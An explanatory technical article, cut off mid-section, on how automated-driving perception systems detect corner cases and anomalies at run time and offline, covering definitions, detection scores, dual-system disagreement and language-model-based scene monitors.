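# Run-time versus offline detection of anomalies and corner cases in visual perception for automated driving

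## What is a corner case, and what separates run-time from offline detection?

Automated vehicles perceive the road with cameras, usually combined with radar and sometimes with laser scanners (lidar). Neural networks trained on large collections of recorded street scenes interpret the camera images. Some situations are rare or absent in those recordings, such as cargo lying in the lane, a flooded road, or low sun blinding the camera. Engineers call a situation a corner case when it is rare or unexpected, matters for driving, and may be more than the perception system can handle.

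Run-time detection of corner cases, which much of the literature calls online detection, takes place while the vehicle is driving, so an alarm can still change what the car does. Offline detection takes place during development or between software releases, when engineers search recorded or simulated data for corner cases to use in retraining and testing the system. The same algorithm can often serve both purposes, but its operating conditions and the consequences of its mistakes are very different.

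### From image to driving decision

In a camera-based driving system, one or more neural networks interpret the camera's image by object detection (drawing boxes around cars, people and signs) or semantic segmentation (assigning each pixel to a class such as road, car or person). A planner then uses the result to choose a path and a speed.

The weak point is the closed list of classes. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär et al., 2019), an early attempt to define the problem, uses the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images from 50 cities. For every pixel, the network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. There is no class for sofas, so the pixels of a sofa lying in the road are still labelled as road, car, terrain or whatever else scores highest. Neural networks tend to be overconfident in such choices,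 so the output may give the planner no sign that something is wrong.

Whether a person catches the error depends on the degree of automation, which the industry grades from Level 0 to Level 5. With driver assistance (Level 2, also marketed as "2+" or "2++"), the car may steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and step in when needed, even without a warning. Interia's *To mogło zmienić sposób korzystania z samochodów. BMW i Mercedes blokują projekt*, a Polish press report, gives Tesla's Full Self Driving Supervised in the Netherlands as an example and adds that the driver stays liable for a crash. At Level 3, the driver may read a book while the system is active, and the manufacturer is liable during that time, according to the same report. The driver must still take over on request, so the request has to come in time. A driverless vehicle, such as a robotaxi, has no driver who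 can take over. As human supervision decreases, safety depends more on a *monitor*, a component that observes the perception system at run time and raises an alarm.

Manufacturers reduce surprises by limiting where and when a system may drive. The roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is designed for are its operational design domain (ODD). Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, had a narrow ODD in the United States. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that it worked on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph.

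An operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of corner cases but does not eliminate them. For example, a mattress can fall off a trailer on a permitted highway in clear daylight. Developers can define an ODD as a set of dimensions, such as road type, weather and speed, with permitted values for each. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) note that one can build unusual combinations from such a list, but that the list omits many corner cases and does not cover anything that depends on how events unfold over time.

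### Three ways to define a corner case

Detection research uses several overlapping terms. An *anomaly* is anything in the camera data that deviates from what a model has learned as normal, whether or not it matters for driving. A *novelty* is anything that differs from the data the model has already processed. According to Bolte and colleagues, every novelty is also an anomaly if the training data are diverse enough to represent normality well. Realistically they are not, so some novelties are ordinary things that nobody happened to record. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) is the statistical term for an input that is very unlikely under the distribution of the training data. None of these terms takes danger into account, and definitions of a corner case differ mainly in whether and how they do.

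Bolte and colleagues define a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. They reason that if a system can predict a sudden or strange event, it will respond adequately, so the event needs no special treatment. The relevance conditions exclude the many unpredictable events that are harmless. For example, an aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the image is almost always irrelevant, as is a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path.

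Their prototype assigns a measurable quantity to each condition. One network predicts the next video frame, and the difference between the predicted and real frames measures unpredictability. The segmentation network identifies the relevant objects. Height in the image approximates distance, so errors near the bottom edge count most. In a demonstration video from Stuttgart, a pedestrian who suddenly crossed the street in a bend received the highest score. This result is encouraging but anecdotal, because there was no labelled set of corner cases for computing error rates.

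The prototype's score also depends heavily on which objects count as "relevant". Bolte and colleagues limited these, for now, to eight mobile classes such as persons, cars and bicycles. Lost cargo is in none of these classes, so it adds nothing to the score unless the segmentation network mistakes it for a car. A crate lying still on the road is also fairly easy to predict from one frame to the next, so it probably would not meet the third condition, even though any driver would want to know about it.

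*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts the three-part definition but in practice sorts corner cases by the level at which something deviates, following a scheme the same group introduced in 2020. The levels run from what should in theory be easiest to detect to what should be hardest. The paper also catalogues examples in enough detail for someone to stage and film them.

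| Level | What deviates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image signal itself, in a few pixels or in many | Overexposure at the end of a tunnel on a sunny day |
| Domain | The general appearance of the world | A car from continental Europe arrives in Great Britain, where everyone drives on the left |
| Object | An object of a kind that the training data did not contain | A bear in a residential street |
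| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual place or an unusual number | A tree that a storm has blown onto the street |
| Scenario | A pattern that shows only over a sequence of images | A person steps onto the road from behind a parked construction trailer |

The catalogue is wider than the definition that Breitenstein and colleagues adopt. It includes overexposure, which is not an object in a location. At the scenario level, it includes "novel" scenarios, such as joining a freeway for the first time, which they say do not increase the risk of collision, and "risky" ones, such as overtaking a cyclist, which the training data do cover. This breadth is useful for planning test drives, and *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, still describes the field in terms of these levels. But as a criterion for whether a given image is a corner case, the scheme leaves a lot to the judgement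 of whoever writes the examples.

Bogdoll and colleagues place another group of corner cases on a "method layer". In these cases, a machine-learning model reaches its limits because its training data were incomplete. They are defined relative to the model, so a scene that looks ordinary to a human can qualify.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build their whole definition on the training data. They object that example-based categories reflect what humans find difficult and ignore what a given dataset covers. Let $D$ be the set of labelled images collected for training, and $P_D$ the probability distribution that these images and their labels form. A new image $\tilde{x}$ with correct label $\tilde{y}$ is a corner case if and only if

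$$P_D(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0,$$

that is, if the combination of this image and this label has a probability near zero under the training data. Schmidt and colleagues then distinguish two ways in which this can happen.

In a *semantic* corner case the content is new while the image as a whole looks familiar, as when a bear stands in an otherwise ordinary street. The label is improbable, and so is the part of the image that shows the new object, but the whole image is not:

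$$P_D(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\text{part}}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{x}_{\text{whole}}) > 0.$$

In a *covariate* corner case the content is familiar and the appearance is new. Cars and people are where they usually are, but in snow, at night, or through a failing sensor:

$$P_D(\tilde{x}) \approx 0, \quad P_D(\tilde{y}) > 0.$$

The older levels map onto this pair fairly well. Pixel and domain cases are covariate, and object cases are semantic. Whether a scene-level case such as the fallen tree is a corner case depends on the model. If the network is sensitive to where things usually stand, the tree affects it as an unknown object would. If not, there is no corner case. Scenarios fit worst because the formulas apply to a single image, which lacks the information that matters, such as the possibility that a child may be hidden behind the parked van.

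The formulas are hard to apply for two reasons. First, if they are read literally, the distribution consists only of the recorded images and gives zero probability to every other image, including an ordinary one taken a second later. The condition becomes usable only once a model has smoothed the recordings into a continuous density, and the answer then depends on that model. Second, the formulas require the correct label $\tilde{y}$ of the new image. A human annotator can supply this label offline but not in the moving car, so a run-time detector has to infer it from the image alone.

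### Why the choice of definition matters

Researchers disagree on whether a traffic jam is an anomaly. Breitenstein and colleagues list a major rush-hour jam as a scene-level anomaly because it contains known objects in an unusual quantity. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operated exclusively in jams. This was nearly true of BMW. TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*, a Romanian press report, describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3 as a motorway system for speeds up to 60 km/h, mainly in jams and slow traffic. The claim is less accurate for Mercedes-Benz, since the later form of Drive Pilot went up to 95 km/h. According to Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, both carmakers have dropped the option from their latest flagship models. BMW did so for lack of demand and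 is continuing development.

TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) reports that in December 2025 China's industry ministry approved a Changan electric sedan for automated driving in a single lane, in congested traffic, at no more than 50 km/h. Because the system may drive only in traffic jams, a detector that treated jams as anomalous would raise an alarm whenever the system was driving, whereas an empty road at full speed would be outside the ODD. The definition of normal therefore has to come from the particular system, its ODD and its training data, rather than from a list of situations that people find unusual.

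Schmidt and colleagues also conclude from their definition that a case stops being a corner case once it is in the training data. If engineers add snow scenes to the training set, snow no longer qualifies. This suits offline work, which aims to find gaps in the training data and close them. It also matters for testing, because if a detector was trained on pictures of lost cargo, finding lost cargo does not show that it can find unknown objects.

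But a situation can stop being a corner case and still be dangerous. Even if the training data contains many pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, the car may still have too little time to brake. Schmidt and colleagues accept this and treat such situations as problems of driving behaviour and limited visibility, which perception on a single image cannot solve. Conversely, an aircraft low in the sky is a corner case by the formula because it has near-zero probability under most street recordings, but Bolte and colleagues chose it as their example of something that is not a corner case.

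Rarity and harm sometimes go together. When Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog of three densities to Cityscapes, the lightest fog was hard to distinguish from clear weather (a separation score of 68, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) and the densest was easy (98.5). From the lightest to the densest fog, the accuracy of one of their segmentation networks, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 75.8 to 68.5 per cent. So the detector tended to miss the fog that did the least damage. But three densities of one simulated effect are limited evidence, and the same may not hold for a small grey object on a grey road.

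I think an alarm in the car needs some test of relevance, because otherwise the car could brake for irrelevant objects such as aircraft. A search for gaps in the training data can start without such a test and leave relevance to the people who review the results. Work on relevance has continued with *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023), which weights the usual accuracy measure for segmentation by how much each pixel matters and uses the weighted measure to narrow down which images count as corner cases.

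### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Whatever the definition of a corner case, a detector computes an *anomaly score* for each pixel, object or image and compares it with a *threshold*. Bolte and colleagues use a score from 0 to 1, and a value above the threshold triggers an alarm. Some authors, including Schmidt and colleagues, reverse the scale, so that a low score indicates an anomaly.

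Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, of which 20 show lost cargo and 980 show ordinary traffic. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags 18 of the cargo images and 49 of the ordinary ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of true anomalies that it flags, is 18/20 or 90 per cent. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of normal inputs that it flags, is 49/980 or 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch the last two cargo images but also flag 196 ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. For a given detector, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

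In this test set, where one image in fifty shows cargo, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means that 49 of the 67 alarms are false. On the road, the proportion of false alarms is far higher because images with cargo are much rarer. A camera that delivers ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour, so a detector that judged each one separately with the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise 1,800 false alarms in an uneventful hour.

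### One detector, two uses

Bolte and colleagues describe using the same detector online and offline. Online, it receives the video up to the present moment and runs beside the driving system as a redundant warning function, reporting how unusual the situation is in each frame. Offline, it searches large amounts of stored video and returns only as many unusual passages as the user requests. Engineers can then keep those passages, discard redundant footage, and show the selected cases to the network more often in training.

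The difference reaches into the arithmetic of the score. Bolte and colleagues first compute a raw error $\epsilon'_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and then rescale it to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\epsilon_t = \frac{\epsilon'_t - \min_{\tau \in T} \epsilon'_\tau}{\max_{\tau \in T} \epsilon'_\tau - \min_{\tau \in T} \epsilon'_\tau}$$

Here $T$ is the set of moments used for comparison. Offline, $T$ can cover the whole recording. In the vehicle, it can only cover the drive so far or a fixed set of validation data from before the release. Suppose the raw error stays between 10 and 50 for the first ten minutes of a drive. A frame that reaches 50 then gets the maximum score of 1. If an error of 210 occurs half an hour later, an offline pass over the same recording gives the earlier frame a score of (50 − 10)/(210 − 10), or 0.2. The frame would therefore trigger an alarm in the vehicle but go unnoticed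 in the offline analysis. Validation data give the vehicle a stable scale, but only while they resemble the roads it drives on.

For run-time detection, developers also have to set the threshold in advance, using validation data to balance misses against false alarms, whereas an offline user can adjust it at any time to get a hundred clips or ten thousand.

| | Run-time detection | Offline detection |
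|---|---|---|
| Time available | Fractions of a second to a few seconds; at 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second | Hours or weeks |
| Access to later frames | None; only the present and the past | The whole recording, before and after the event |
| Computing power | The on-board computer, which also runs perception and planning | A data centre, with room for larger models and repeated passes |
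| Human review | None before the car has to react; a driver or remote operator may step in afterwards | People can check and label every clip that the detector selects |
| Consequence of a miss | The car drives on as if nothing were unusual, possibly into a collision | The gap in the training or test data stays open and may show up later on the road |
| Consequence of a false alarm | Needless braking, a needless stop or a needless request to take over | Wasted storage and reviewers' time |

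Access to later frames matters most at the scenario level. When a pedestrian disappears behind a parked van, an offline detector can use later frames to determine where the person reappeared, while the vehicle has to act before that is known. Human review matters most for false alarms, because a reviewer can reject a wrong selection in seconds without risk to anyone. A miss is harder to correct in either setting. In recorded data, nothing marks the missed case, and if the detector fails to detect a whole type of object, the selection may omit every example of it.

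How a vehicle can respond to an alarm depends on its level of automation. Bogdoll and colleagues note that companies often call in remote assistance as soon as the vehicle detects a corner case or leaves its ODD. They also describe how a fleet vehicle can save a recording for engineers to review later when it detects a match with a described corner case, a use that fits neither column of the table. This detection has to work within the vehicle's limits on time and computing power and without knowledge of what comes next, but a false alarm only uses some storage and doesn't cause braking.

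## How does a detector in the vehicle recognise something it was not trained on?

A run-time detector has no correct label to compare with, so it computes its anomaly score from indirect evidence, such as how strongly the perception network responds to an image, how close the image lies to the training data, or how well another model can reconstruct the image. Each kind of evidence works for some levels of corner case and is nearly useless for others. Computing the score can take anywhere from almost no time to many seconds per image.

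### Scores from the network's own output

A *logit* is the score that a segmentation network computes for one class at one pixel. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest detector takes the largest of these values, the *maximum softmax*, as the network's confidence and raises an alarm when it falls below a fixed threshold. *Entropy*, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, uses all the values and rises as the probability spreads over more classes.

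Both scores depend only on the differences between logits. If every logit of a pixel drops by 6, the softmax values stay exactly the same, although the network is now responding much more weakly. Two other scores keep this information. The *maximum logit* is simply $\max_k z_k$, and the *energy* is

$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

A low maximum logit or a high energy counts as a sign of an unknown object. The following made-up logits for a three-class network show how the scores can disagree.

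| Pixel | Logits (road, car, person) | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a car | 2, 10, 4 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 10 | −10.0 |
| On a sofa in the road | −4, 4, −3 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 4 | −4.0 |
| On the edge between a car and the road | 8, 8.2, 1 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 8.2 | −8.8 |

The network labels the sofa as a car with 99.9 per cent confidence, higher than its confidence for the real car. A softmax threshold of 0.9 would flag the harmless edge and miss the sofa, while an energy threshold of −6 would flag only the sofa.

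In practice, an unknown object often gets low logits because it has few of the features that the network has learned to look for. The usual training procedure does not enforce this, since it only optimises the softmax values, so an object with enough car-like features can get a high logit for "car" and pass all of these output-score tests. The advantage of output scores is that the network has already computed the logits, so the detector adds a few operations per pixel and needs no retraining.

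### Uncertainty of the model

Another way to detect misplaced confidence is to run several slightly different versions of the network and check whether they agree. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets these versions from a single network. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on at run time and passes the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units switched off each time. An *ensemble* uses several networks trained separately from different random starting points.

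In both cases the detector averages the softmax outputs, $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p^{(t)}$, and can then compute how much of the entropy comes from disagreement:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose one pass gives a pixel 90 per cent "car" and 10 per cent "terrain", and another gives the reverse. The average is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69, while each pass alone has an entropy of 0.33, so $I$ is about 0.37. If both passes had given 50/50, the average would be the same but $I$ would be zero. Both passes would show the pixel as ambiguous, as on the edge of a car, with no sign of anything new.

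The amount of computation grows with the number of passes. If one pass takes 40 milliseconds, twenty passes in a row take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 11 metres. An ensemble of five models needs five times the computing power and memory of one. Breitenstein and colleagues mention a variant that takes a moving average over successive video frames, which could spread the passes over time.

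*Evidential* methods aim to get an uncertainty from a single pass. The network outputs one positive number $\kappa_k$ per class, which one can read as the amount of evidence for that class. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. In the form that Schmidt and colleagues use, the uncertainty of a pixel is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa_k}.$$

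If each of the 19 Cityscapes classes has a value of 1, there is no evidence for any class and $u$ is 1. If the value for "car" rises to 172, the sum becomes 190 and $u$ falls to 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues build on two networks of this kind, U3HS and Prior2Former. U3HS also clusters neighbouring uncertain pixels into separate objects, which a planner can use more easily than ungrouped pixels.

Pixel uncertainty works less well for changes that affect the whole image. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged U3HS's uncertainty over each image to detect real fog, rain, snow and night, the separation score was 30, where 50 is chance. The bad-weather images usually had lower average uncertainty than the clear ones. The researchers suggest that averaging hides the spatial pattern of the uncertainty, and that these networks learned to respond to small unknown objects but handle a general change of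 appearance poorly.

### Distance from the training data

The layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, which describe the content more abstractly than the pixels do. Engineers can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them.

The *Mahalanobis distance* needs only the mean $\mu$ of the stored features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new feature vector $f$ it is

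$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}.$$

The covariance matrix scales each deviation by how much the feature normally varies. If one feature normally varies by about 10 and another by about 1, a deviation of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. A single mean describes street scenes crudely, because they may form separate clusters, such as motorways and town centres. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several such clusters, each with its own mean and covariance.

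Nearest-neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the clusters. Schmidt and colleagues average the features over the whole image to get one vector $Z'$, look up the 50th closest vector $Z_{(50)}$ among the training images, and use

$$s = -\lVert Z' - Z_{(50)} \rVert^2$$

as the score, so that a low value indicates an anomaly. The features already exist because the segmentation network computes them anyway. What remains is the memory and the search. With 10,000 training images and 2,048 features each, the stored vectors take up about 80 megabytes.

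Both the nearest-neighbour and the mixture version reached a separation score of 99.9 on the same bad-weather images where average uncertainty had failed. Averaging over the image makes them good at this but poor at finding small things. When Schmidt and colleagues pasted white boxes into the images to imitate a failing sensor, the mixture version did not reliably detect boxes smaller than 0.7 per cent of the image area. In a Cityscapes image, that is a square with sides of about 120 pixels, which is larger than most lost cargo appears when it is still far enough away for the car to brake comfortably. To find objects, a detector has to compute distances separately for each pixel or region.

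A large distance also doesn't show why an image differs from the training data. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained a feature-based detector called FCDD to separate clean roads from damaged ones and got an almost perfect result, which they attribute largely to the data. The clean roads came from Cityscapes and the damaged ones from a dataset recorded with different cameras in different countries, so the detector could succeed by telling the datasets apart. The same doubt applies whenever a test takes its normal images from one dataset and its anomalies from another, as Schmidt and colleagues partly do.

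### Rebuilding and predicting the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it only on normal scenes, expecting it to rebuild those well and unfamiliar content badly. The anomaly score is the difference between the original image $x$ and the rebuilt image $\hat{x}$, for example the mean of $(\hat{x}(i) - x(i))^2$ over all pixels $i$. Breitenstein and colleagues consider this approach applicable at every level in principle but note that its results for unknown objects tend to be less meaningful. An autoencoder may rebuild an unfamiliar object such as a plain grey crate quite well, because its edges and surfaces resemble those of familiar objects, and may blur a normal leafy tree.

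*Resynthesis* avoids part of this problem by generating an image from labels alone. The segmentation network labels every pixel, and a generative network turns those labels into a new street scene. If the segmentation network has labelled a sofa as road, the new image shows asphalt there, and comparing it with the camera image reveals the mismatch. This method suits object-level corner cases, but the vehicle has to run a second large network and a comparison step for every frame.

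Detectors can also use temporal information through next-frame prediction. Bolte and colleagues train an autoencoder to predict the current frame $\hat{x}_t$ from earlier frames, and combine the prediction error with segmentation in four steps.

1. They compute the error of each pixel, $e_t(i) = \hat{x}_t(i) - x_t(i)$. Fine texture produces large errors even in ordinary scenes, so they blur both images before subtracting.
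2. They set the error to zero wherever the segmentation network sees something other than one of the eight mobile classes, such as persons and cars.
3. They square the remaining errors and weight each by its height in the image. With $h_i$ as the row of pixel $i$, counted from the bottom, and $H$ as the number of rows, the sum is
$$\epsilon'_t = \sum_i e_{t,\text{rel}}^2(i)\left(1 - \frac{h_i}{H-1}\right).$$
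4. They rescale the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

The images have 256 rows. An error of 20 in row 51 therefore counts as 20² × 0.8 = 320, and the same error in row 204, much further up, counts as 20² × 0.2 = 80. To locate a corner case, the detector can sum the weighted errors separately over small patches, such as 32 by 32 pixels.

The pedestrian who crossed suddenly got the highest score in the demonstration video, but an oncoming car close to the vehicle also scored high, and so did overtaking a car that was turning right. Both are everyday events that the network had not learned to predict. It had trained on only two short videos, so more data might help, but the approach depends on a model that predicts ordinary events well enough for a failed prediction to indicate an unusual one.

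### Regions that no class accounts for

In the networks described so far, the classes compete for each pixel and one of them has to win. Newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former work differently. They propose a set of masks, each covering one region of the image, and assign class probabilities to each mask, including the option that it contains nothing. Let $m_i(x)$ be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which mask $i$ covers pixel $x$, and $p_i(k)$ the probability that mask $i$ belongs to class $k$. The total support for class $k$ at that pixel is $S_k(x) = \sum_i p_i(k)\, m_i(x)$, and a simple anomaly score is

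$$A(x) = 1 - \max_k S_k(x).$$

For a pixel on a car, one mask might cover the pixel with a value of 0.95 and have a 0.98 probability of being a car. The support for "car" is then 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, and the anomaly score is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. For a pixel on a sofa, the road mask might stop at the sofa's outline and cover the pixel with a value of 0.1, and no other mask might cover it at all. The score is then about 0.9. The support values for the different classes need not add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. The method fails when the road mask also covers the object, which is most likely for flat or small objects whose colour resembles the road. The method again adds little computation if the vehicle already uses such a network.

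According to Schmidt and colleagues, most detectors that extend Mask2Former are also trained on sample outliers. Typically, engineers cut objects out of an unrelated photo collection, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to give every class a low score on the pasted pixels.

Researchers disagree on whether training a detector on example anomalies defeats the purpose. Breitenstein and colleagues call it "self-defeating", because the network would learn to detect only similar objects. Schmidt and colleagues use a definition that leads to a similar position, and they choose methods that need no outliers for training. But they attribute some of their uncertainty method's failures on weather and new places to the lack of outlier training.

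The argument for training on pasted objects is that they can teach the network a tighter boundary around "road" and "car", which would help it with objects that resemble none of the samples. Experiments have to show whether it does. It seems reasonable for a developer to use outliers if they help, provided that the tests use kinds of objects that were absent from the samples.

### Which method for which level?

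In 2021, before most of the mask-based detectors existed, Breitenstein and colleagues recommended families of detection methods for their levels of corner case. Those recommendations still show why one detector is unlikely to cover every kind of corner case.

| Level | Recommended approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, whole image (overexposure) | A classifier trained on examples of the fault | The fault varies little, so examples can cover it |
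| Pixel, small area (dead pixels) | Simulated faults in training, or prediction over time | Engineers can simulate the fault, and it does not move with the scene |
| Domain (snow, another country) | A measure of the distance between features or distributions | The change affects the whole image; examples of one new domain may not help with the next |
| Object (a bear in the street) | Confidence scores, Bayesian uncertainty or resynthesis, trained on normal data only | The possible objects are endless |
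| Scene, unusual number (a demonstration) | Counting the objects of each class against a threshold | Each object alone is familiar |
| Scene, unusual place (a fallen tree) | Bayesian uncertainty, possibly with knowledge of where each class normally appears | The class is familiar, so only the context is informative |
| Scenario (a person steps out from behind a trailer) | Comparison of predicted and real frames | No single image has to look strange |

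Most of these recommendations are informed guesses. Breitenstein and colleagues based them on which methods others had applied at each level and on their own reasoning, without testing the methods against each other.

### Checking the camera itself

A blinded or dirty camera can hide an anomaly from the detector. If mud on the lens blocks the view of a crate, no score computed from the image can reveal the crate. A separate check therefore has to establish whether the camera is producing a usable image.

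For glare and overexposure, Breitenstein and colleagues favour an ordinary classifier trained on labelled overexposed and normal images. Their objection to training on examples does not apply here because overexposed images look much alike. They see the lack of labelled driving data as the main obstacle. They also recommend looking for overexposure and underexposure together, because both can occur in one image at a tunnel exit, where the opening is white and the walls are black.

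Dirt, a leaf on the windscreen and dead pixels affect a small area of the image. Engineers can draw such faults onto training images and add a class for them to the segmentation network, which then also locates them. A detector can also use movement to find them. As the car drives, the road and the buildings shift through the image in a way that the detector can estimate from earlier frames, while a dead pixel or a leaf stays in the same place. This method works only while the car is moving, and it has to allow for other parts of the image that stay still, such as the car's own bonnet or a vehicle ahead travelling at the same speed.

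### Disagreement between two driving systems

A detector can also use the planner's output. If two different systems process the same scene and produce different driving decisions, at least one of them may be wrong. *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to Tesla's Autopilot by comparing its steering with a neural network's. Disagreement predicted 90.4 per cent of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. How useful that is depends on how often the two systems also disagree in ordinary driving.

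In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*, Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer (2024) tested the idea on a research vehicle in Munich with two systems of different design. A modular system, with separate components for perception, planning and control, drives the car. An end-to-end network, which goes directly from sensor data to a planned path, runs alongside it but cannot steer the car. Because the network only provides a check, it need not run as fast as the main system. The researchers suggest allowing it about 1.2 seconds, a human driver's typical reaction time to something unexpected, so it can be fairly large.

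They compare steering and speed separately. For steering, they take points $i = 1, \dots, n$ along the planned path and compare the sideways positions that the two systems choose:

$$Lat(t) = w_m \max_i \left| lat_{\text{mod},i} - lat_{\text{e2e},i} \right| + w_{avg}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| lat_{\text{mod},i} - lat_{\text{e2e},i} \right|$$

If the paths differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 metres at three points, the maximum difference is 1.5 and the average is 0.6, which add up to 2.1 when both weights are 1. Kaljavesi and colleagues set both weights to 1 because they had too little data to choose better ones.

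For speed, the network outputs one of four hazard classes, from 3 (no immediate danger) through 2 (braking may soon be necessary) and 1 (brake for a pedestrian) to 0 (brake at once). With $\delta sc$ as the change in this class and $\delta v$ as the change in the modular system's target speed, the alarm is

$$Long(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta sc(t) < 0 \text{ and } \delta v(t) \geq 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

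In words, the network sees more danger than a moment ago and the modular system is not slowing down.

On the test track, a pedestrian stepped into the road from a partly hidden position. The modular system did not react correctly, and the safety driver braked. The end-to-end network had moved to a more dangerous class, so the speed check would have raised an alarm. The steering check caught no corner cases. When the modular system correctly pulled out to pass a parked vehicle, the network's steering output would have kept the car in the middle of the lane. Kaljavesi and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the simulated driver that the network had learned to imitate, which could not steer around obstacles. The speed check also missed some cases and raised some false alarms. The researchers did not count these errors, so the test shows only that the method can work.

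Its main weakness is that the two systems may make the same mistake. In this vehicle they had more in common than their designs suggest. Both used the same camera and lidar units, the network received lidar data that the modular system had already processed, and the network was trained partly on object boxes from the modular system's perception. If that perception regularly missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian would also be missing from those boxes.

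### Monitors that use language models

A car can react wrongly to a scene in which every object is familiar. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, start with two problems that Tesla drivers had encountered. A truck carrying switched-off traffic lights caused a car to detect a stream of traffic lights ahead, and a stop sign pictured on a billboard made a car brake. The detections were arguably correct, because there really was a traffic light or a stop sign, but the car did not recognise that these signals did not apply to it. Elhafsi and colleagues call this a *semantic anomaly*, an unusual combination of things that are individually familiar.

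Twice per second, their monitor uses an object detector that accepts free-text descriptions to list objects in the scene, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A large language model is prompted with the list, reasons step by step about each item and decides whether anything could cause unsafe behaviour. They tested the monitor in the driving simulator CARLA on 20 ordinary drives past stop signs and traffic lights, 34 drives with misleading signs or lights, and 15 with a strange object such as an elephant in the next lane. They compared it with a Mahalanobis detector and SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is. They also tested whether each monitor noticed plain errors by the car's object detector in ordinary scenes.

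| Monitor | Semantic anomalies: detection rate / false-alarm rate | Perception errors: detection rate / false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% / 22% | 9% / 42% |
| SCOD | 30% / 7% | 80% / 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% / 21% | 39% / 55% |

The language model was by far the best at detecting semantic anomalies but did worse than chance on perception errors. That fits its design, since it receives only a description of the scene and has no access to the output of the car's perception system. Elhafsi and colleagues therefore see the two types of monitor as complementary.

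The 92 per cent figure needs some caution because an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view, whereas false alarms were counted at every check. A monitor that raised alarms at random, independently in 22 per cent of checks, would catch about 92 per cent of anomalies that stay in view for five seconds. The comparison with the other monitors is more informative, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate under the same rule and caught only half as many anomalies.

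Most of the mistakes came from the translation into text. For example, the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard. With perfect descriptions taken from the simulator, the detection rate rose to 100 per cent and the false-alarm rate fell to 8 per cent.

### A fast check paired with a slow reasoner

Large language models produce their reasoning word by word, which may be too slow for a moving car. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) propose a two-stage system called AESOP. A fast check detects only whether the current scene is unusual. If it is, a slow language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and what to do about it.

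The fast check is a distance method applied to text. A small language model converts each scene description into a vector, called an *embedding*, in which similar meanings lie close together. Before deployment, engineers store the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$ of normal scenes. At run time, the score of a new embedding $e_t$ is its negative similarity to the closest stored one:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_{i} \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

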